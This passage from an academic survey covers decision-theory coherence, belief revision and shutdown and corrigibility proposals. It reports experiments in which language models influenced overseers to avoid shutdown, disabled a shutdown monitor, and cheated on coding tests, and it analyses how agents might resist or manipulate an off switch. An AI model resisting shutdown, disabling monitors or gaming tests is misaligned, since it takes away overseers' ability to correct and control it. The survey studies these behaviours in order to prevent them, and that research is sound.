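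Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that agents that start with ordinary goals should become more goal-directed as they become more coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to develop a desire for one exact sequence of trades, or for something unrelated to the balls. Coherent agents also waste less effort. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans gets less done than it would under any one of them.

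According to AI Impacts, this happens only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. AI Impacts concludes that some pressure towards coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter.

### Broome's limit on dividing outcomes

In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering to home because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay home. If cowardice is a good reason for that last preference, staying home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome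 from staying home after refusing Rome, and Maurice's preferences contain no cycle. Otherwise, the two outcomes are the same and he is irrational. An apple doesn't seem any better for having replaced a pear, so by this test the fruit trader's preferences are cyclic again.

Broome's rule gives the axioms content only when combined with a separate theory of which preferences are rational. That may suit a philosopher judging Maurice, but someone predicting an AI system needs to know which differences the system responds to, whether or not they are good reasons. The system's choices can't fully settle this, because nobody can offer it a choice between "an apple instead of a pear" and "an apple instead of a quince". Each of these outcomes exists only within its own pair of options. Thorstad used the same freedom to divide outcomes more finely against the power-seeking theorems when he counted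 each color of the "game over" screen as a separate outcome.

### Adding outcomes to the list

However finely we describe the outcomes, the agent may discover one that isn't on the list. Bayes' rule can't handle this, because it can't raise a probability of zero. This is a failure of realizability, and the agent has to add a hypothesis or outcome it had never formulated. Columbus could plan for reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not for finding a continent he had never heard of. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) uses his voyage as an example and derives a rule for revising beliefs after such a discovery.

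In their model, a state specifies the consequence of every available act, so two acts and two possible consequences give $2^2 = 4$ states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to $3^2 = 9$. Discovering a third act instead splits each old state in two, which gives $2^3 = 8$.

Karni and Vierø assume that the agent satisfies the expected utility axioms both before and after the discovery. Two further axioms connect its old and new preferences. The agent must rank lotteries over the old consequences as it did before. And if two acts have the same results in all the new states, the agent must choose between them as it would have done when it knew only the old states. They prove that for any two old states $s$ and $s'$ with positive probability, the old probabilities $\pi$ and the new probabilities $\pi^*$ satisfy

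$$\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s')} = \frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')}.$$

The proof compares acts that differ only in the old states. The agent's choices between these acts haven't changed, and those choices determine the relative probabilities it assigns to the old states, so these probabilities haven't changed either.

Suppose Columbus gave a 50% probability to reaching India, 30% to turning back and 20% to sinking. If he now gives 40% to reaching an unknown continent, the other three outcomes share the remaining 60% in the same proportions as before, so they get 30%, 18% and 12%. This is called "reverse" because the agent adds a possibility and scales the rest down, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating removes possibilities and scales the rest up.

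The theorem doesn't explain where the 40% comes from. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where an agent's prior comes from either. The comparison is fair, but an agent can still satisfy every axiom while giving the new continent almost any probability and any value.

Later papers weakened the other assumptions. In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), Karni and Vierø showed that a version of the result holds for agents that have probabilities but don't maximize expected utility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allowed a discovery to rule out some old states as well as add new ones.

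### When a new possibility changes the old odds

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that keeping the old odds is not always reasonable. In one of their examples, your partner says she will be working late, but that evening you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they are planning your surprise party, and an affair now seems less likely relative to their being just warm friends.

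A defender could respond by restricting the rule to the old possibilities. Suppose you gave an affair 90% and friendship 10%, and now give "friends planning a party" 50%. The old possibilities shrink to 45% and 5%, so their odds are still nine to one, but friendship of either kind now has 55%. The rule holds for the old possibilities but fails for the broader claim of friendship. Steele and Stefánsson consider a restriction of this kind, in which only probabilities conditional on "how things were before" must stay fixed. They argue that there is no general way to say what this phrase covers, because a new idea can change how the old ones relate to one another.

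Another of their examples supports this. You are choosing whether to see a film that could be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. It then occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. Say you began with even odds and now give easy language 80%. If 70% of films in easy language and 30% of the others are thrillers, the probability of a thriller is now

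$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62.$$

The old odds have changed although nothing was added outside the old possibilities. You only divided them more finely.

One could say that you first added the distinction without changing the odds, and then learned something about the film. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, since you received no new evidence. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead has the agent first revise its set of possibilities and then extend its beliefs to cover them. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. The counterexamples show that a reasonable agent can violate the axioms that connect its old and new preferences, though Karni and Vierø's theorem still follows from those axioms.

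### When the old outcomes disappear

Karni and Vierø's agent keeps its old outcomes and adds to them. An agent might instead discover that its goal refers to things that don't exist in its new model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. For example, if a programmer defines a goal about temperature in terms of the movement of atoms, and the agent later adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal. AIXI avoids this problem because its goal concerns only its reward signal, which it receives whatever the world is like. But designers care about the world rather than the signal, which an agent might manipulate.

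De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. Let $\phi$ map each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If $U$ is the old utility function, the utility of a new state $s$ is the expected value of $U$ under $\phi(s)$. He chooses $\phi$, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other's predictions as accurately as possible.

His example is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It thinks the corridor has four squares and then discovers that it has five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best of ten computer searches matched the squares like this:

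| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand end is therefore still worth 1 and every other square 0, as it should be. If the goal had instead been to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would make the new fourth square worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5. That is correct only if the programmer meant "next to the right-hand end" rather than "third from the left". These were the same square in the old model, so she had no reason to say which she meant.

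The method also never gives a new state a higher value than the best old one, because it averages old values. An agent using it could not rate an unforeseen discovery above everything on its original list. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and hopes that others will find better ones.

### Can a superintelligence rank what it doesn't know?

*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, an online essay under discussion by early 2026, argues that a superintelligence should be able to make discoveries, so it must pursue plans without knowing what they will produce. The essay concludes that a superintelligence can't rank these plans coherently.

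In the essay's toy model, one function turns sensor data into internal variables, a second models how those variables are related, and a third ranks plans. The variables are always slightly out of date by the time the system ranks anything. This rarely matters in familiar situations, but a system that extrapolates beyond its data may reach several conclusions and have no basis for choosing among them. Depending on which is true, the same plan might rank first, fourth or tenth.

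The essayist offers a scientist who searches for alien life as an example of an agent that is incoherent but doesn't choose a dominated strategy. The search might lead to an invasion, peaceful contact or only a Nobel prize, and she has no idea how likely each outcome is. She searches anyway, for the sake of searching, "the incoherent consequences be damned".

Readers found the toy model hard to follow. One asked what each function took as its input and why the system didn't simply rank states of the world. The essayist replied that nobody can rank states of the world, only representations of them. This is true, but it doesn't conflict with the theorems, because their outcomes can be representations. De Blanc's problem of whether a representation keeps its meaning as the agent learns arises for coherent and incoherent agents alike. Another reader asked whether the real obstacle was undecidability,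 since no program can settle every logical question. The essayist called that a related but separate problem and said the argument concerns uncertainty about inputs.

A plan whose possible results rank first, fourth and tenth doesn't occupy three places in the ranking, and neither does a lottery ticket. The essayist rejects this comparison because a lottery has known probabilities. But subjective expected utility theory doesn't need them, since it derives probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a Nobel prize alone is worth 10 to the scientist, peaceful contact is worth 100 and staying at home is worth 0. She gives the prize alone a 90% chance and peaceful contact 10%, so searching is worth 19. Then she thinks of an invasion, worth −1,000, and keeps the relative odds of the first two results the same. If she gives an invasion a 0.1% chance, searching is worth about 18. If she gives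 it 10%, searching is worth about −83.

The essayist would say that any probability she picks is arbitrary. This objection has some force, because reverse Bayesianism doesn't supply a probability and an unprecedented event has no track record from which to estimate one. But if she doesn't pick one, she is left with a set of probabilities and no ranking between searching and staying at home. Alternatively, she could plan for the worst case, as an infra-Bayesian agent does. She would then give up completeness or independence, but she wouldn't give the same plan two different ranks.

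The example also fails if she values the search for its own sake. A utility function that gives 1 to searching and 0 to everything else fits her behavior exactly, so she is coherent. The essayist anticipates this objection in a footnote and replies that the way we divide her options into units is arbitrary. This is Shah's point about histories again, and it means nobody can call her incoherent without first fixing the outcomes.

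Karni and Vierø (2016) also give a counterexample to the claim that an agent can't coherently rank plans with unknown results. They give axioms for an agent that expects to discover consequences it can't yet describe, and represent its choices by expected utility. The agent assigns a probability to making such a discovery and a utility to the unknown consequence, even though that consequence may not exist. If the scientist gives such a discovery a probability of 20% and a utility of 50, it adds 10 to the value of the search. A real system might not satisfy these axioms, but the essay claims that a superintelligence *necessarily* violates coherence.

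An agent that is coherent at each moment can also be exploited by anyone who knows more. A dealer who has already thought of an invasion could sell the scientist a telescope when she values the search at 19, mention the danger, and buy the telescope back for almost nothing. She violates no axiom before or after the sale. The essayist rightly says that discovering things first protects against this kind of loss, but an expected utility maximizer has the same reason to explore.

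## Shutdown theorems without complete preferences

An agent with no preference between running for a long time and running for a short time may have no reason to resist shutdown. Gaps in an agent's preferences may therefore be a safety feature, although they can also look like a weakness for traders to exploit. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) posed the problem that this idea is meant to solve, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, passes this behavior on to any agents it builds, and otherwise pursues its goal well. According to *New paper* (2014), MIRI's announcement of the work, nobody had shown that any proposal met all these demands.

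### Paying the agent to accept shutdown

Suppose an agent expects to earn \$10 if it keeps running and nothing if someone presses the button. It will pay almost \$10 to stop them. If its designers add a reward of \$20 for shutting down, it will press the button itself. *Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the reward exactly between these extremes. The agent gets its normal utility $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + \theta$ if somebody does, where $U_S$ is its utility for shutting down and

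$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}].$$

Both cases then have the same expected value, so the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of either.

Arbital's online reference page *Utility indifference* adds that the agent should also want to keep the button working. Compensation doesn't achieve this, since the agent won't pay even a cent to reconnect a loose wire to the button. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that such an agent also plans as if shutdown will never happen. Offered \$50 today or \$100 next year, it waits for the \$100 even if it is almost certain to shut down tonight, because the compensation makes up the difference.

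Soares and colleagues found another problem, which they called *managing the news*. Suppose the agent will soon learn whether staying on is worth \$20 or nothing, with equal probability. If it leaves the button alone, it expects \$10. If it arranges for someone to press the button whenever the news is bad, the button stays unpressed only when the news is good. This raises $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}]$ to \$20 and increases the compensation to match, so the agent expects \$20 whether or not the button is pressed and has a reason to cause its own shutdown.

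### Why complete preferences make the button matter

In 2024 Thornley proved theorems that explain why such attempts keep failing. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the first of them. The agent can leave the button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make that more likely. Thornley assumes that:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
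- Its preferences are transitive.
- It favors a higher chance of the better of two lotteries.
- Moving probability between results to which it is indifferent makes no difference to it.
- It plans by working backwards from what it would choose later.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, only about what follows.

Such an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, and reliably causes the button to be pressed if it has the opposite preference.

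The agent can leave the button alone only when it has no preference between the early and late shutdown outcomes, and completeness makes this rare. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between earning \$2 before an early shutdown and \$5 before a late one. It must then prefer \$2 with the early shutdown to \$4 with the late one, and \$6 with the late shutdown to \$2 with the early one. For each early amount, at most one late amount makes it leave the button alone, so an agent that cares enough about money to be useful will usually care about the button too. Thornley also proved that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button.

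### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's solution is to drop completeness. A *trajectory* is everything that happens in one run of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent satisfies *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST) if it has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

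For example, an agent might prefer more money to less in runs of equal length, but have no preference between any short run and any long one, whatever they pay. If this lack of preference were indifference, the agent would be indifferent between \$2 in a short run and \$1 in a long one, and between \$1 in a long run and \$1 in a short one. Transitivity would then make it indifferent between \$2 and \$1 in a short run, but it prefers \$2. POST therefore requires preferential gaps, which an agent can have without accepting sure losses, as the case on money pumps showed.

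Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent has no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. This raises the worry that a POST agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. Even if it disables the button, it should assign some probability to an early shutdown. Resisting and allowing shutdown are then lotteries over the same possible run lengths, with different probabilities.

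POST doesn't cover such lotteries, so Thornley needs further assumptions. One group, which includes Lederman's Negative Dominance, extends the lack of preference from trajectories to lotteries over trajectories of different lengths. Thornley also assumes that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to change the odds of getting each one. For example, if you have no preference among the flavors on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel, you won't bribe the owner to favor one.

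These assumptions together imply *neutrality*. If one option is at least as good as another at every possible length, and better at some length, a neutral agent always chooses it. How the choice changes the odds of each length makes no difference. Suppose the agent in the example can keep working or spend \$1 on disabling its off switch:

| Option | Chance of a short run | Earnings in a short run | Earnings in a long run | Expected earnings |
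|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 90% | \$2 | \$5 | \$2.30 |
| Disable the switch | 10% | \$1 | \$4 | \$3.70 |

An agent that maximizes expected earnings disables the switch. A neutral agent keeps working, because that earns \$2 instead of \$1 if the run is short and \$5 instead of \$4 if it is long.

This kind of reasoning is usually a mistake when a choice affects the odds. A driver who refuses to pay \$10 to protect his car might argue that he will be \$10 richer whether or not somebody smashes the windshield. He is wrong because he prefers an intact windshield and paying makes one more likely. Thornley replies that his agent has no such preference for a long run over a short one.

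Getting from POST to neutrality requires an extra assumption, since an agent could choose randomly between lengths that are certain and yet pay to change the length when it is uncertain. Thornley expects training to discourage such payments. If a robot picks randomly between two identical cups of coffee, its user presumably doesn't care which one it brings, and will penalize it for paying the barista for a particular one. This argument is weaker for the length of a run, because users often do care how long a system keeps working. Random choices between lengths would then not reflect what users want, so trainers would have to instill them on purpose.

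Neutrality also prevents resistance only if resisting makes the agent less able to achieve its goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, since resistance takes time and computing power that could have gone towards that goal. An exception is an agent that blocks the only off switch incidentally, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of it. He suggests installing several switches. A neutral agent also won't use resources to repair a broken switch, but his version of the shutdown problem doesn't require it to.

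### What a neutral agent will still do

Neutrality gives no verdict when one option is better in a short run and the other in a long run, as when an agent can spend money now or invest it. With a few more assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger condition called *Neutrality+*. The agent chooses the option $X$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_l u_l(X_l),$$

where $u_l(X_l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the run has length $l$. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Without those probabilities, the agent behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect how long it will run. Designers can still make some lengths count for more by changing the scale of $u_l$.

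This agent's preferences are complete over all lotteries with the same possible lengths, which Thornley argues are the only options it will meet in use. The gaps in its preferences matter in training. Wentworth's argument that agents tend to complete their preferences is therefore weaker here than it might seem. But Thornley proves that neutral agents violate independence, and there are separate money-pump arguments for independence. An agent that wanted to avoid those pumps might change its own preferences and start resisting shutdown. He expects such changes to take substantial resources and be easy for people to notice.

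Neutral agents can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn \$1 honestly or steal \$2, and will make another \$100 if it then keeps running. Honest work has a 1% chance of early shutdown and expected earnings of \$100, while theft has a 99% chance of early shutdown and expected earnings of \$3. The neutral agent steals because theft yields more both if it is shut down early (\$2 rather than \$1) and if it keeps running (\$102 rather than \$101). Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law, which is a good answer if they can undo the damage.

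The problem of managing the news also returns. Suppose an agent has made \$2 by the time a coin lands. After heads, it will have a long run but earn nothing more. After tails, it has an 80% chance of an early shutdown and will earn another \$3 if it escapes. Before the toss, it can build a robot that would reduce the chance of early shutdown after tails to 20%. The robot doesn't change what the agent earns in a short run, but it raises average earnings in a long run from \$2.50 to \$3.33, because more of the long runs now follow tails. A neutral agent will build the robot if it is free. If both lengths count equally, an agent satisfying Neutrality+ will pay up to about 42 cents for it.

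Thornley expects real robots to cost too much. He also argues that a neutral agent won't give anything up to hide what it is doing, so people will probably notice and stop it. POST doesn't rule out an agent building others that resist shutdown. Thornley mainly replies that an agent can easily copy itself, and exact copies will be neutral too. To make capable agents that aren't neutral, the agent would probably have to set up a new training process, which people could watch for.

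### Training for neutrality

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function meant to produce POST agents. They called it *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent repeats the same task many times and can't tell which lengths it chose before. In run $i$, the reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

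$$\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of earlier runs of the length the agent has chosen, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8, there are two lengths, and the first three runs were long. In the fourth run, the multiplier $\lambda^{n-(i-1)/k}$ is 0.72 for another long run and 1.40 for a short one. An agent without memory does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

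The first experiments used simple agents in *gridworlds*, small mazes of squares. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks instead. In one of their gridworlds, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it presses a button that gives it a third. It can reach a coin worth 2 in two steps and a coin worth 4 in three.

They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, $-\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l$. With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness was the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen. Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in gridworlds they had not seen before:

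| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that picks one length 79% of the time has a neutrality of about 0.74. The ordinary agents were more useful in the gridworlds they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from memorizing those gridworlds.

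They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice versions of the task. In a typical test of 1,000 questions, it chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times. When they gave it the option of influencing a human overseer to avoid shutdown, it did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained with an ordinary reward. But a model that chose at random would score about the same, so this test can't show whether the model had become neutral.

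The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* contains a better test. Each of 500 questions offered an option that made a long run more likely but lowered the score at every length. The option still raised the expected score, so an expected utility maximizer would choose it and a neutral agent would not. DReST training reduced the average probability of choosing it from 62% to 30% in Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. Both models ended below the 50% that random choice would give, so they had moved towards neutrality, although their training contained no lotteries. This is the best evidence so far for the step from POST to neutrality, but a fully neutral model would never choose the option.

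In further tests, influencing shutdown led to a better score at every length. A neutral agent should therefore influence shutdown. Qwen tended to, but Llama was less likely to, apparently because it had learned in part to avoid influencing shutdown at all. The researchers have not yet tested agents on long computer tasks.

### The price of not caring about time

Thorstad objects that an agent can perform far below its potential and still count as fully useful under the definition of usefulness. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or press a button and collect 100 in a long one. A maximally neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet its usefulness score is perfect. He compares the agent to someone who evades taxes because he will be richer for not paying whether or not he goes to jail. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number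 of coins would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

Thornley (2025) anticipates part of this objection. The agent chooses at random between trajectory lengths only when it is certain how long each trajectory will last. Under uncertainty, it can invest for the long term and use resources to avoid accidents. If only a shutdown signal ends a trajectory, being wrecked by a car does not count as shutdown, so a robot has a reason to wait for a gap in the traffic. But the agent still ignores how its actions affect the chance of shutdown, even when its user would want it to keep running, and the theft example shows that this can lead to large losses.

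Thorstad also doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile, because he thinks Thornley's first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request also gives the agent evidence that continuing may do harm, much as in the off-switch game. And an agent that respects people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying a request and tampering with the button, so it violates the theorem's last assumption. Thorstad adds that in an experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown once the instructions explained how to comply.

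This criticism limits what we can conclude from the theorem about well-behaved agents, but Thornley intends POST as a backstop for agents that fail to learn respect for human wishes. Whether POST is worth its drawbacks depends on how often training fails in that way and whether the same training would still instill POST. Thornley expects it would, because POST is simple and trainers can easily observe how long a run lasts. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

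### Changing the goal and keeping complete preferences

The *corrigibility transformation*, which Rubi Hudson introduced in 2025, needs no preferential gaps. Like Nayebi's agent, which gets a reward for waiting, Hudson's agent has complete preferences and a reason to accept correction. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from almost any goal and changes it in three steps. The agent first gets the ability to refuse shutdown or a change of goal at no cost, which makes costly ways of preventing them pointless. Its reward for each action is then the value it predicts for that action under the old goal *if it refuses*, whether or not it does. Finally, it gets a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. The new reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

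$$R_C(s,a) = Q(s, a \text{ while refusing}) + \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if the agent accepts,}\\ 0 & \text{if it refuses,}\end{cases}$$

where $Q$ is the predicted value under the old goal. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has nothing to gain by surviving.

Suppose a robot wants to reach a target worth 10. On the direct route, there is a 50% chance that someone asks it to shut down before it arrives. A detour that costs 1 lets it disable such requests. With $\delta = 0.1$, the values are:

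| Action | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Take the detour and refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour and accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now goes directly to the target and shuts down if anyone asks. Because it gets a bonus for accepting the request, it violates Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering as such.

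Hudson proved that an agent with the new goal has no incentive to avoid correction and performs as well as it would with the old goal until the first correction request arrives. The theorem requires that the old goal assign no value to its own preservation, and the performance guarantee assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. People must also ensure that blocking requests leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. An extended version of the theorem covers agents that the original agent builds, but it assumes that designers can list the actions that would create an agent with an incentive to avoid correction.

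Hudson criticizes POST for its effect on performance and for giving weight to surviving a shutdown command even when survival is very unlikely. Thornley responds to a similar case by arguing that a neutral agent would use almost no resources to resist. The transformation, like utility indifference, also has a planning problem. It values actions as though the agent will refuse every request, so an agent that expects to shut down tonight will still choose \$100 next year over \$50 today.

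Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions, without training them. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the original goal and 1% of the time with the transformed goal. They still cheated in 92% of cases with the transformed goal.

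## World-model theorems without perfect, deterministic or all-seeing agents

An off switch is useful only if an overseer knows when to press it. In Hudson's tests, even the models that left their monitor alone usually cheated. To stop a harmful plan in time, the overseer has to predict its effects, and many AI safety proposals assume that she has an accurate model of the agent's surroundings. She may not have one, since AI systems already make predictions in fields that scientists don't know how to model. But if every capable agent must contain a model of its world, and she can infer that model from the agent's behavior, she could use it to check the agent's plans.

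It isn't obvious that capable agents need such a model. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine that keeps reacting to what it senses can therefore behave intelligently without representing anything. Many successful agents are *model-free*, meaning they learn which actions work without a separate component for predicting the results.

### The good regulator theorem

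In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem whose title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", became a slogan. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby call this policy a model because it assigns an action to each state of the environment, but it may assign the same action to every state. For example, if a greenhouse does best with its vent closed in all weather, a vent that is always closed is a good regulator and, by this definition, a model of the weather.

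Representation theorems for expected utility don't fill the gap, because they fit beliefs to an agent's choices without showing that those beliefs are true.

### Adapting to a changed environment

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a more substantive theorem. A causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Their agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision. Someone then changes the environment, and the agent decides again, knowing what has changed.

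Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients have an infection, including 80% of those with a fever, and an agent scores a point for each correct diagnosis. These figures don't show whether infections cause fevers or fevers cause infections. Now suppose a faulty heating system gives everyone a fever. If infections cause fevers, having a fever no longer indicates infection, so still only 30% of patients are infected and the best diagnosis is "not infected". If fevers cause infections, 80% are now infected and the best diagnosis is "infected". Assuming that nothing else causes both, the agent's choice shows which causes the other.

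Combining changes reveals the probabilities too. Say infections do cause fevers, and the overseer, in a simulation, also infects each patient with probability $q$. An optimal agent switches to "infected" when $q + 0.3(1-q)$ passes one half, at $q = 2/7$. An overseer who sees the switch there can work backwards to the 30%.

The theorem is that, for almost all environments of this kind, an optimal agent's choices under all mixtures of such changes determine the graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ instead of zero, the recovered graph may omit weak causal links, and the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Richens and Everitt also recovered approximate causal models from simulated agents in 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables each.

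Richens and Everitt (2024) assumed that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which suits an agent that diagnoses patients but not one that treats them. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed this assumption, so the result also covers a factory robot that moves around and alters products. Its algorithm queries optimal policies.

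### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The environment is an MDP without a reward function. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. A subgoal might be to reach a certain state eventually or to get a certain result at the next step. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

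The agent sees the true state, receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible. If the best possible agent would repair a machine 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this agent must repair it at least 60% of the time. The condition covers only competence, so it doesn't matter how the agent works or whether its preferences satisfy any axioms.

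The theorem is that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, with

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof is an algorithm that offers the agent bets. Suppose that a heavy door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it. The overseer, who doesn't know this, gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

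- Press the green button, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most $k$ times.
- Press the red button, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than $k$ times.

The robot's first action commits it to a bet, so the overseer needs to see only that action. When $k$ is 20, the red bet succeeds 98% of the time, so a perfect robot presses red. When $k$ is 29, red is still the better bet, succeeding 54% of the time against 46% for green. When $k$ is 30, green succeeds 55% of the time, so the robot switches. The algorithm subtracts a half from the $k$ at which the robot switches and divides by the number of trials, which gives an estimate of 0.295. Using binary search, an overseer can find a perfect robot's switch in about seven questions.

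An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the robot can't choose green at $k = 27$, because green then succeeds 30% of the time, which is less than half of red's 70%. Each trial adds two subgoals and the button adds one, so a goal with 100 trials has depth 201.

| $\delta$ | Values of $k$ where the switch can come | Largest error the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
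| 0 | 30 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 28 to 32 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 24 to 36 | 0.145 |

Even a robot that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate yields a fair estimate. For any $\delta$ below 1, the error approaches zero as the depth grows.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. Suppose each push has a one in a thousand chance of setting off an alarm. With 100 trials, a robot that believes the alarm can never go off chooses correctly on every bet about it. Even for a perfect robot, the bound needs about 4,000 trials to guarantee an error of at most half the true probability. Overseers often care most about rare accidents, where the theorem gives the weakest guarantee that an agent has learned the true probabilities.

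The agent "contains" a model only in the sense that the overseer can calculate the probabilities from the agent's choices. The proof doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan, and a table listing the right button for every bet would satisfy the theorem. The model also contains less about causes than the one in the 2024 theorem. If infections and fevers appear in the same time step, an agent can pursue every goal perfectly without knowing which causes which.

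### Short-sighted agents and the first experiment

The companion theorem concerns *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals they must meet immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect myopic agent's policy puts no limits on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If two levers are always equally likely to turn on a light, either choice is optimal whether that chance is 1% or 99%.

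They tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps.

| Goal depth | Average error after 500 steps | Average error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

For scale, if an action has five equally likely results, each has a probability of 0.2. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, yet the algorithm still recovered fairly accurate models from the better-trained ones. However, the agents planned using explicit models of the environment, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can find a model known to be there, but not that a model-free agent has one.

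### Agents that toss coins or can't see

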